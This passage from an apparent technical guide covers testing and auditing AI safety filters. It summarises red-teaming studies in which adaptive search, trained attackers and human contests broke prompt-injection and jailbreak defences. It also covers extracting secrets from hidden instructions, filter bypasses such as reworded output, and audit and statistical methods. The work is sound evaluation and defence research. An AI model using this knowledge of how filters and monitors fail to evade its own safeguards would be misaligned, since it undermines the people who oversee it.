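Step five shows how much of the result is due to the filter. Replaying the attacks the team developed against the filter would not be a fair comparison, because those attacks are adapted to it.

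Suppose the team breaks two of 50 questions within ten hours, three within 30 and nine within 60. The result at 60 hours is 18%, but it is still rising, so nobody should treat it as a ceiling. OpenAI makes the same point about tests of what models can do. It cites a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised scores by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million.

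It is somewhat reassuring when an attack's success rate stops rising with more queries, but a single run can get stuck. In their study of twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search up to 800 queries per scenario, and its success usually levelled off after 100 to 200. Results varied widely between runs, and they think several independent runs would do better. Testers should therefore use some of their queries to restart the search from scratch.

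### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is the broadest demonstration of how much difference adaptive attacks can make. It examined four kinds of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection: adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering inputs or outputs, and using checks meant to be secret from the attacker. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

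The team considered attackers with three levels of access: full access to the model's internals, access to its outputs with numerical scores, and access to its outputs alone. It did not restrict computing power, because it wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computation that would take. For each defence, the team chose whichever of four kinds of attack seemed most likely to work. Three were automated: one used the model's gradients, one trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one used a language model to revise earlier attempts. The fourth relied on people. The team checked successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only exploited flaws in the automatic scoring.

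The contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks was greatest for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools to do office and travel tasks, succeeded 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Nasr's team also tested Llama 3.3 70B, the model that MetaSecAlign's developers started from. In the team's own runs, the extra training reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but reduced the adaptive search's success rate only from 100% to 96%.

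The next table gives results for seven other defences, all protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rate is the share of attacked scenarios in which the attack worked. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 75% |
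| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Secret check | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard did best of the filters, but the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small advantage if someone adjusted them to block only an acceptable number of harmless inputs. A company comparing PIGuard with PromptGuard on attack rates alone would miss the drop in completed tasks.

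The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini even without any defence, whereas the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who added a useless defence to that model and ran only the fixed attack could have reported that no attacks succeeded.

### People against automated search

Nasr's team also ran a contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but were not told which defences might be in place. The team reports that the entrants beat every challenge.

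The contest also shows how misleading a success rate per attempt can be. On one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and only 0.4% with it, but entrants still got through. On another challenge, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. The filter probably didn't make attacks easier. Entrants could choose how much effort to spend on each version, and people who find a working method tend to submit many variations of it.

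For 29 scenarios, the team could compare people with the automated search. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. This is often a fair comparison for a company that can afford a contest, but it compares many people with a single run of a program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Automated search is therefore already about as good as a capable individual at this task, and a company can rerun it on every new version of its filter.

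### What the twelve results leave open

The study is strong evidence that the original tests were too weak. We can infer less from it about what the chemistry company's lone attacker could do, since the team had unlimited computing power and some of its attackers saw a detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone with an ordinary account sees only a refusal. In prompt injection, the attacker may not see even that, because the agent belongs to somebody else.

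Still, in the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. A person could send 110 messages in an evening, so the lack of feedback is probably a bigger obstacle for a lone attacker than the number of attempts.

The choice of defences also limits the study's conclusion. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because planted instructions can't change the plan and the attack would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They say such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Even if that's true, the study doesn't prove that every possible defence fails.

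The study's results support strong adaptive testing more directly than they support hiring outside testers. The people who broke the defences were mostly outsiders, but they also adapted their attacks and worked much harder than the original testers. The study had no group of developers who attacked their own defences with the same tools and budget. Such a group might have found most of the same weaknesses.

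One comparison isolates the effect of knowing the design. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details. Hiding the design helped a little, but most attacks still worked.

The chemistry company could measure the value of outsiders itself by giving three of its own engineers and three outsiders the same design documents and software, and 60 hours each, then comparing which questions they break. Six people are too few for a precise answer. But if the outsiders find a serious weakness that all three engineers missed, the company will know that its own testing has a gap.

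### The output filter that leaked nothing

A later study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026), reports a defence that did hold. The researchers put three secrets, such as an access code, in a chatbot's hidden instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, scored the replies and used them to write the next ten. The study compared nine configurations, from no defence to every defence combined. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off.

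After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked fairly good. Only the undefended chatbot had revealed everything, although five others had started to leak. When the team continued for up to 500 rounds, all five failed almost completely, the first at round 39 and the last at round 277. The last to fail had security rules at both the start and the end of its hidden instructions. Its worst leak in the short test was a single phrase, but it revealed all three secrets in the long one.

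The attacker typically extracted almost nothing for many rounds and then nearly everything in a single round. A flat curve of success against effort can therefore be misleading, and Deep and colleagues warn that a test of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds may seriously overestimate a defence. For the defence that lasted longest, even a 200-round test would have been misleading.

Two configurations never leaked: an output filter alone, and all the defences combined, including that filter. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. The study reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though this may be the figure for each configuration, since it describes three runs of 5,000 attacks on each. When the team removed the output filter from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a secret.

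A simple filter like this is probably hard to defeat, because it doesn't interpret the reply and so an attacker can't persuade it of anything. But the test could not detect the filter's most likely failure. The filter blocked replies that contained certain text, and the scoring program counted a leak only when it found such text in a reply, so almost any reply that got past the filter would count as safe. Both programs would miss a secret that the chatbot had reworded or encoded, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The result of zero leaks is good evidence that the filter's code worked as written, but much weaker evidence that no attacker could have learned a secret.

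The other limits are more ordinary. The team tested the defences on only one underlying model and didn't try attacks that build up over several messages. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. An independent replication would be useful, though none of this makes the results wrong.

In a better test, someone who doesn't know the secrets would try to work them out from the delivered replies. The chemistry company couldn't use the same kind of filter anyway, because it has no list of every sentence that might help somebody make the gas. Its filter has to classify answers by their meaning, and the people grading the test should judge that meaning independently of the filter.

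## Reviewing the design, the code and the developer's evidence

In Deep and colleagues' study, the filter and the scoring program searched for the same text. Anyone who read both programs could have seen this, but the automated attacker could not have detected it, however many messages it sent. Independent reviewers look for such problems in the design, the code, the records and the developer's reasoning.

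### Faults that an attack can miss

The table lists five faults that could leave the chemistry company's users unprotected even if a skilled attacker gets nowhere.

| Fault | Why an attacker may miss it | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs a different version from the one it tested | She can't see the version or its settings | Compare the running code and settings with the record of the test |
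| Some traffic bypasses the filter | She uses the public website, and the gap is in a partner's app | Compare the number of answers sent with the number the filter checked |
| Logs are missing | Her attack works or fails the same way without them | Ask staff to retrieve a few known conversations |
| Staff respond slowly to a break | Her work ends when she reports it | Send a practice report at a weekend and time the response |
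| The conclusion goes beyond the evidence | She never sees the company's reasoning | Trace each part of the claim to a test result |

For the second fault, suppose the chatbot sent 1,000,000 answers last week and the filter's log shows 940,000. The other 60,000 either bypassed the filter or went unlogged, and the reviewer has to find out which. Testers on the public website could make thousands of attempts without finding any of this.

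*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion about a whole company or system based on one part of it. One cause is *configuration drift*, in which the company changes something around the model after the test. It might relax a filter's threshold, or send some users' requests to a different model at busy times. The tested model hasn't changed, so people may assume the old result still applies.

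### What 3,200 attackers missed in Switzerland

In early 2019 Switzerland tested a new online voting system from Swiss Post, the national postal service. About 3,200 people from 137 countries attacked it for four weeks, according to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019). They submitted 173 findings, of which the authorities and Swiss Post confirmed 16, all minor. Nobody got into the system or changed a vote. But Swiss Post had also published the source code, and by the time it announced the results, people who read the code had sent in another 84 findings, including three critical ones.

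The critical errors affected the system's ability to reveal fraud. The system was meant to let voters check that it had recorded their votes correctly, and to let auditors check mathematical proofs that nobody had altered the votes afterwards. *How not to prove your election outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues) showed that someone who controlled part of the system could manipulate votes and still produce proofs that passed. *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (Swiss Federal Chancellery, 2019) pointed out that the first flaw researchers reported gave outsiders no way into the system. The attackers' failure to get in was therefore no evidence that the proofs worked.

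One error involved a mismatch between the report on the system's security and the specification. The report described a proof that appeared correct to Haines and colleagues, but the specification and the code used a different one. A reviewer who read only the report would have had no reason to object.

Another of the errors also affected an older Swiss Post system that cantons had used since 2016, and Swiss Post withdrew that system from the 19 May vote. The company ruled out past manipulation, because the error would have produced invalid votes, which always show up in the count.

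The existing control and certification processes had not detected the flaws, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020). Under the old rules, Swiss Post itself commissioned most of the examinations, and accredited bodies carried them out. But according to Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting*, Swiss Post said the first error had come to light in 2017 and had not been fully corrected. So in at least one case somebody had already found the fault, but nobody made sure the repair worked.

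The Swiss Federal Chancellery then commissioned three outside reviews of the older system. Its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* lists reviews of the cryptographic code, the protocol and operational security. The reviewers thought well of Swiss Post's operations but found further vulnerabilities in the system, so a review of operations alone would have been favourable.

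The case is good evidence that reading code can reveal faults that an attack misses. It is weaker evidence about why the earlier examiners failed, because publication both let more people see the code and attracted specialist cryptographers whom nobody had hired.

### The steps of a review

Reviewers should settle the scope first. For the chemistry filter, they list each part of the written claim and every product, app and customer that the filter is meant to cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something important.

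The reviewers then request the filter's design and change history, a list of the routes by which users reach the model, and records of past incidents. They also request the results of every test the company ran, including the ones it abandoned or didn't publish. The company may have a good reason to withhold a document, but if it doesn't give one, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as they would in a financial audit.

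Interviews show how people actually work. The design may say that the chatbot stops answering if the filter crashes, but the engineer on night duty may explain that she turns the filter off until morning because customers complain. Reviewers should talk to her without her manager present and then check the logs for the nights when the filter crashed.

Next, the reviewers examine the code and configuration to check that what is running matches what the company tested. For its new trials, the Swiss Chancellery planned to require a build and installation method that guarantees this match. Reviewers also follow an answer through the code to see what happens after the filter flags it. This check might have exposed the software error that Anthropic's first bounty found. They also check that staff can't alter the logs. The Chancellery's expert advisers recommended regularly simulating an investigation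 to find out whether the system had recorded the right information.

The reviewers then rerun some of the developer's tests. Suppose the company reports results for 200 questions, and ten of the results are wrong. The chance that a random sample of *m* questions includes at least one wrong result is

1 − C(190, *m*) / C(200, *m*)

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* questions from *n*. A sample of 20 has a 66% chance of including a wrong result, and a sample of 50 has a 95% chance. If only one result is wrong, however, a sample of 50 will miss it three times out of four. Random sampling is good at exposing general carelessness but bad at finding a single crucial mistake. Reviewers should therefore also pick results deliberately. The Frontier Model Forum suggests ones that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold.

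The reruns won't match the original results exactly, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The reviewers should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept.

Once the checks are finished, the reviewers write up each finding with its evidence, its severity and the part of the claim it affects. The company sees a draft and can correct factual mistakes or supply evidence the reviewers missed, but it can't negotiate the conclusions. Its objections go into the record along with the reviewers' answers. Swiss Post does this publicly in *Independent audit*, which gives its written responses to individual experts' reports.

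Finally, the reviewers write their opinion. For the chemistry filter, they might write that the website and the phone app ran filter 7 at the tested settings from 1 to 19 June, and that the reviewers reproduced 49 of the 50 results they sampled. They might add that they have no opinion on how the company responds to breaks, because it withheld its incident records. This is more useful to a reader than a certificate because it shows which parts of the claim the reviewers checked.

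### Confirming the developer's work, and the case of gpt-oss

Most of these steps confirm work the developer has already done. The Frontier Model Forum divides confirmation into replication, methodology review and holistic review. It calls testing by other methods a robustness assessment, which covers the red-teaming and adaptive evaluations described earlier.

One kind of confirmation can miss a mistake that another would catch. Suppose the chemistry company measured false refusals with 2,000 questions about holidays. *Replication* would reproduce the excellent score. *Methodology review*, which checks whether a test measures what it claims to, would reject the questions but miss a programming error that counted some refusals as answers. *Holistic review*, which checks the argument from the results to the decision, would catch the error if the company concluded from 60 hours of failed attacks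 that nobody could ever break the filter. The Forum lists this mistake, treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, among the reasoning flaws reviewers commonly look for. None of these three methods would find a new way past the filter.

OpenAI used methodology review for gpt-oss, a release of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can't enforce a filter on a model that runs on somebody else's computer. OpenAI therefore estimated the worst case by fine-tuning the models itself, as an attacker might, to see whether they could reach what its safety framework calls High capability in areas such as biology or cyber attacks.

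Over several weeks, OpenAI showed outside assessors its fine-tuning approach and records from its evaluations, and collected structured recommendations for improving the method and the evaluations. OpenAI says it did not ask outsiders to repeat the experiments because doing so required infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. A weaker attempt probably wouldn't have revealed much about the worst case.

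The feedback led OpenAI to change the final fine-tuning process. OpenAI says the gpt-oss paper and system card list the recommendations it adopted and explain why it declined the others. Its summary of the review doesn't list the individual recommendations, so readers need those two documents to judge whether it declined anything important. The chemistry company should also publish its reasons for declining recommendations, because saying only that it accepted most of the advice could hide an important refusal.

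OpenAI's reasons for not repeating the work are convincing, and the Forum agrees that methodology reviews are most useful early on, while the developer can still change the test. But such a review depends on the developer's own results. If the fine-tuning had gone wrong unnoticed, the models would have looked safer than they were, and the records might not have shown the problem. Reviewers can ask for a copy of the fine-tuned model and test it with their own questions, which costs far less than repeating the training.

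### Four levels of assurance

One reviewer can spend three weeks with a chat window and another a year inside the company, and both can report that they found no serious problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) so that readers can tell how strong a conclusion an audit can support. The cost estimates they give are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access and methods | What it can detect | What it can miss |
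|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several model versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents; the auditors' own tests | Basic failures of safety measures; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; safety cases, test logs and decision records; interviews; rerunning a sample of internal tests | Negligence; results the company picked because they looked good | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; long-running concealment |
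| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs the company didn't disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspection of hardware; several separate teams; unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

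In January 2026 the paper considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year with some investment. It called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of its authors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

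The levels describe how closely auditors examined a system, not how safe it is. A filter could pass at AAL-1 and fail at AAL-2, because AAL-1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At the chemistry company, they would probably not discover that the night engineer turns the filter off.

The review described above needs roughly the access of AAL-2. It should cost much less than $1 million because it covers one filter, while the paper's estimate is for an audit that also looks at the company's wider practices. At the higher levels, a developer would have to account for all its computing hardware, but the chemistry company doesn't need to do that to show that its filter checks every answer.

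### What the law requires

An Illinois law will require large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. It is aimed at companies with revenue above $500 million (MS Law Group, *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, 2026). The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026), a year after the act takes effect.

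The act also requires these developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year. Among other things, the framework must cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, its measures against them and its use of outside evaluations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The act includes rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). A reviewer who sends a practice report on a weekend will therefore also learn whether the company could meet its legal deadline.

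California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act served as models for the Illinois law, but neither requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both laws and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. Reviewers could also draw criteria from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which addresses largely the same risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover.

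An audit of compliance may not reveal much about whether a safety mechanism works. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to "test the filter before each release". The developer could keep that promise by running the same 200 familiar prompts every time, and an auditor could confirm that it had. If the developer instead promised 60 hours of attacks by new outside testers and set a pass mark, the auditor would have to check for much better evidence. How much the Illinois audits reveal about filters will probably depend a good deal on how specific the developers' frameworks are.

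### Keeping audits from becoming a formality

Critics of mandatory audits can fairly cite Switzerland, where legally required independent examinations missed serious flaws. An AI developer could likewise supply a document for every item on an auditor's checklist while nobody looks for problems the checklist leaves out. Brundage and colleagues support auditing, but one of the most urgent risks they name is that it becomes a "checkbox exercise".

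One answer is to change who commissions the audits and who carries them out. The Swiss Federal Chancellery decided to commission most examinations itself and to choose examiners for their knowledge of cryptography, software or security, without requiring accreditation. Its advisers thought the right expertise mattered more than certification. The Chancellery kept formal certification for the running of Swiss Post's data centres, where a standard checklist is more useful. A January 2026 report for the Chancellery describes another examination of the system between June and December 2025. All the earlier reports are public.

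Auditors also need room to use their judgement. A standard procedure makes audits easier to compare, but a developer can learn to satisfy it. Brundage and colleagues would therefore standardise the steps and let auditors choose their own tests and criteria. They also want a body that inspects audits and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the board that the United States created to oversee the auditors of public companies after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

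These reviews require AI experts, who are scarce. Many hold shares in the companies that need auditing or have recently worked for one. Excluding them all might leave too few competent auditors, but letting them lead audits would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving them narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no direct stake in the company and is responsible for the whole audit. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided the lead auditor knows enough to challenge their work.

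The chemistry company could also measure how good its reviewers are. Somebody outside the filter team could plant ten faults in an isolated copy of the system, such as a missing log or an app that skips the filter, and count how many the reviewers find. The share they find is a rough estimate of *p* in the earlier formula for clean tests. If the chance of a serious fault was 50% before the review, and real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, a clean review of the real system lowers that chance to about 17% if the reviewers found eight planted faults, but only to about 44% if they found two. Real faults are probably harder to find, since planted faults can only be of kinds that somebody has already thought of, but missing eight of the ten is still reason enough not to let reviewers sign an opinion.

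## Reading the result

Suppose the chemistry company's testers make 200 attempts to break the filter and none succeeds. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A filter that fails on average once in every hundred attempts would still stop all 200 about 13% of the time.

### The rule of three

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no breaks in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

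(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. No breaks in *n* independent attempts gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 attempts, the limit is 1.5%. With one break, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with five breaks it becomes 10.5.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and how many patients they studied for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much when testing a filter, because the upper limit doubles if the grader misses half of all real breaks.

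The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its leak rate at 1 in 5,000. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 200 leaks. The true rate could also be zero, but we can't tell from the count whether it is.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a system with a given true failure rate would pass a test with no failures. Kaur works at a security company's research lab, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

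| True rate | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, which is enough to detect failures that happen once in a hundred attempts but reveals little about failures that happen once in ten thousand. Kaur therefore argues that clean results are more useful than some critics allow, provided the failure would otherwise be common. A clean run of 520 attempts is nearly 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

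A developer can learn more from a test that found no failures by measuring how close each attempt came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test query's probability of producing a dangerous answer, even if the model usually refuses it. They find that −ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) rises in a roughly straight line with ln *n*, where *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one in *n* queries exceeds. They fit the line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to forecast the risk from a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten.

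That is a useful early warning, although ten queries are a small sample for a forecast. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so its forecast does not cover attackers who adapt.

### When the attacker learns

The rule of three has the same weakness. It requires attempts to be independent and equally likely to succeed, but the attacker in Deep's study used each round's replies to write the next round. In Kaur's view, such a campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, and a second trial requires somebody else to start from scratch.

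Deep's team ran three long campaigns against each of the two configurations that did not leak. The 3/*n* approximation is too rough for three trials, but the exact 95% upper limit on the campaign success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. So the result that seemed to limit leaks to 1 in 5,000 attempts is also consistent with a similar attacker succeeding in more than half of all campaigns. The 63% is probably too pessimistic for a filter that simply searches for fixed text, but that judgment is based on the filter's design rather than the 15,000 attempts.

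Among the defences that broke in that study, the last to fail leaked no secrets in its first 276 rounds, or 2,760 attempts. At that point, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 1 in 900 attempts. The defence leaked all three secrets in the next round.

An attacker who keeps partial progress is also much more dangerous than one who has to start over. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task as a chain of steps that an AI agent must complete in order. If each of the *k* steps has a small chance *p* of success, the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*^*k* when every failure sends the agent back to the start, and roughly (*Bp*)^*k* / *k*! when the agent keeps the steps it has passed. With four steps, a 1-in-1,000 chance at each and 100 attempts, the chance is about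 1 in 10 billion for an agent that starts over and 4 in a million for one that keeps its progress.

The paper then examines what can be concluded from a clean test of such a task. Suppose testers try each of four steps ten times and every try fails. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if they erase none, even though the test results are the same. The model concerns what agents can do rather than how well filters work, but a jailbreaker who finds half of a method can also resume from there later.

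Fixed tests have a milder version of this problem, because many of their prompts are variations on a few ideas. If prompts come in groups of *m* and results within a group have correlation *ρ*, the usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose the chemistry company runs 2,000 attempts, with 25 variations on each of 80 techniques, and *ρ* is 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, which leaves about 590 effective attempts and raises the limit after a clean run from 0.15% to about 0.5%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends statistical models that handle the grouping directly.

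Planted faults can test attackers as well as reviewers. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, which means running the same procedure on a system known to be vulnerable. The chemistry company could give its testers both the real filter and a copy with a known flaw, without telling them which is which. If they can't break the flawed copy either, their failure to break the real filter is weak evidence that it is sound.

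### Anthropic's comparison of classifier systems

Anthropic kept developing its Constitutional Classifiers after the first bounty, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares several later systems. The first has separate filters for requests and answers, as in the original design. The second uses a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. The third does the same in two stages, with a classifier that uses less compute passing suspicious conversations to a better one.

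Bounty participants tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the paper, a break is high-risk if it gets answers to at least six of the eight questions and each of those answers earns at least half the points of an answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | High-risk breaks | Queries | Breaks per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
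|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |

The first system's rate is about twice the second's. To see how easily chance could produce that gap, take the 15 breaks on the two systems together. The second system received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If the systems were equally strong, each break would have a 24.5% chance of falling on the second, which should then have had three or four of the 15. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

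Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.245^*k* × 0.755^(15 − *k*), for *k* = 0, 1 and 2, ≈ 0.25

That is a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.25. In other words, two equally strong systems would produce a gap at least this favourable to the second about a quarter of the time. (The paper doesn't include this test. The *p*-value is a separate calculation from its published counts.)

The test also treats queries as independent, which they aren't. One participant may send thousands of them, and someone who finds one weakness may quickly find a related one. The evidence is therefore probably weaker than the *p*-value indicates.

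None of this shows that the two systems are equally strong. On the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the second system's break rate runs from about a twentieth to about twice the first system's rate. Fifteen breaks are too few to narrow that range. Even if the second system had received 695,000 queries and had six breaks, the *p*-value would have been 0.08. Comparing the third system with the first gives a *p*-value of 0.11.

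The bounties also differed in ways that a *p*-value doesn't account for. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the other two protected Claude Opus 4, though the paper argues that the classifier matters much more than the model it protects. For the third system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants the old ones with their grading guides. It also raised the top reward and paid relatively more for universal jailbreaks.

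Anthropic also stopped deducting credits for queries. Participants may then have sent more queries per idea, which would lower the number of breaks per query even if the classifier were no stronger. But the second and third systems refused less ordinary traffic than the first, so greater strictness doesn't explain their better figures.

### A stricter criterion

The counts change a good deal if a break has to answer all eight questions. They drop from 13, 2 and 5 to 4, 1 and 0. Under this criterion the third system looks unbroken and better than the second, whereas the high-risk rates of the two were almost identical. (The paper describes the required detail a little differently for the third system, so the criterion may not have been exactly the same.)

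Zero breaks in 569,000 queries gives an upper limit of 5.3 per million. The first system's four breaks work out at 5.8 per million, so even the zero result doesn't show a large improvement. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's count of zero was therefore accurate for its participants but did not show that no such jailbreak existed.

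Anthropic's final production system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the best record. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 queries, participants found one high-risk break and no method that answered all eight questions. The paper concludes that nobody found a universal jailbreak. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost far less to run than the other systems.

That conclusion depends on requiring answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The single high-risk jailbreak got answers to at least six of the eight, so it would seem to qualify under that definition. Requiring all eight is reasonable for a weapon that takes many steps to build, but readers should see the count under both definitions.

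The production system also had the smallest test. It had one high-risk break in 198,000 queries, which gives an upper limit of 24 high-risk breaks per million, higher than the 18.7 observed for the first system. It may well be the strongest of the four, but the bounty alone doesn't establish that.

### Success rates that measure different things

Two attack success rates can look comparable when they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study that reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 answers to each request, while the 31% came from a single answer. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 98% of cases.

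The Microsoft researchers then sent an older model plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, 50 times each. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, also counting any success in about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreak's apparent strength came from repetition. A report on a new attack should therefore include the success rate of plain repetition with the same number of tries.

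Even within a single test, the failure rate can depend on whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur points to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which said that four of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response, with five responses sampled per prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, but the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.2% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640). The rate per response matters to users because they receive responses, but nobody can calculate it from the published count.

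Grading errors can also create a difference where none exists. If a grader catches a share *t* of real breaks and wrongly counts a share *f* of failed attempts, and the true rate is *α*, the measured rate will on average be

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The grader is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Reporting only the grader's overall accuracy would hide this.

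In principle, a reader can reverse the formula to recover the true rate as (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). In the earlier grading example, the measured rate was 6.7%, *t* was 1 and *f* was 5.8%, which correctly gives 1%. But if *f* could be anything from 5% to 6.6%, the true rate could be anything from about 0.1% to 1.8%. For a strong filter, having people check every apparent break is better than relying on this correction.

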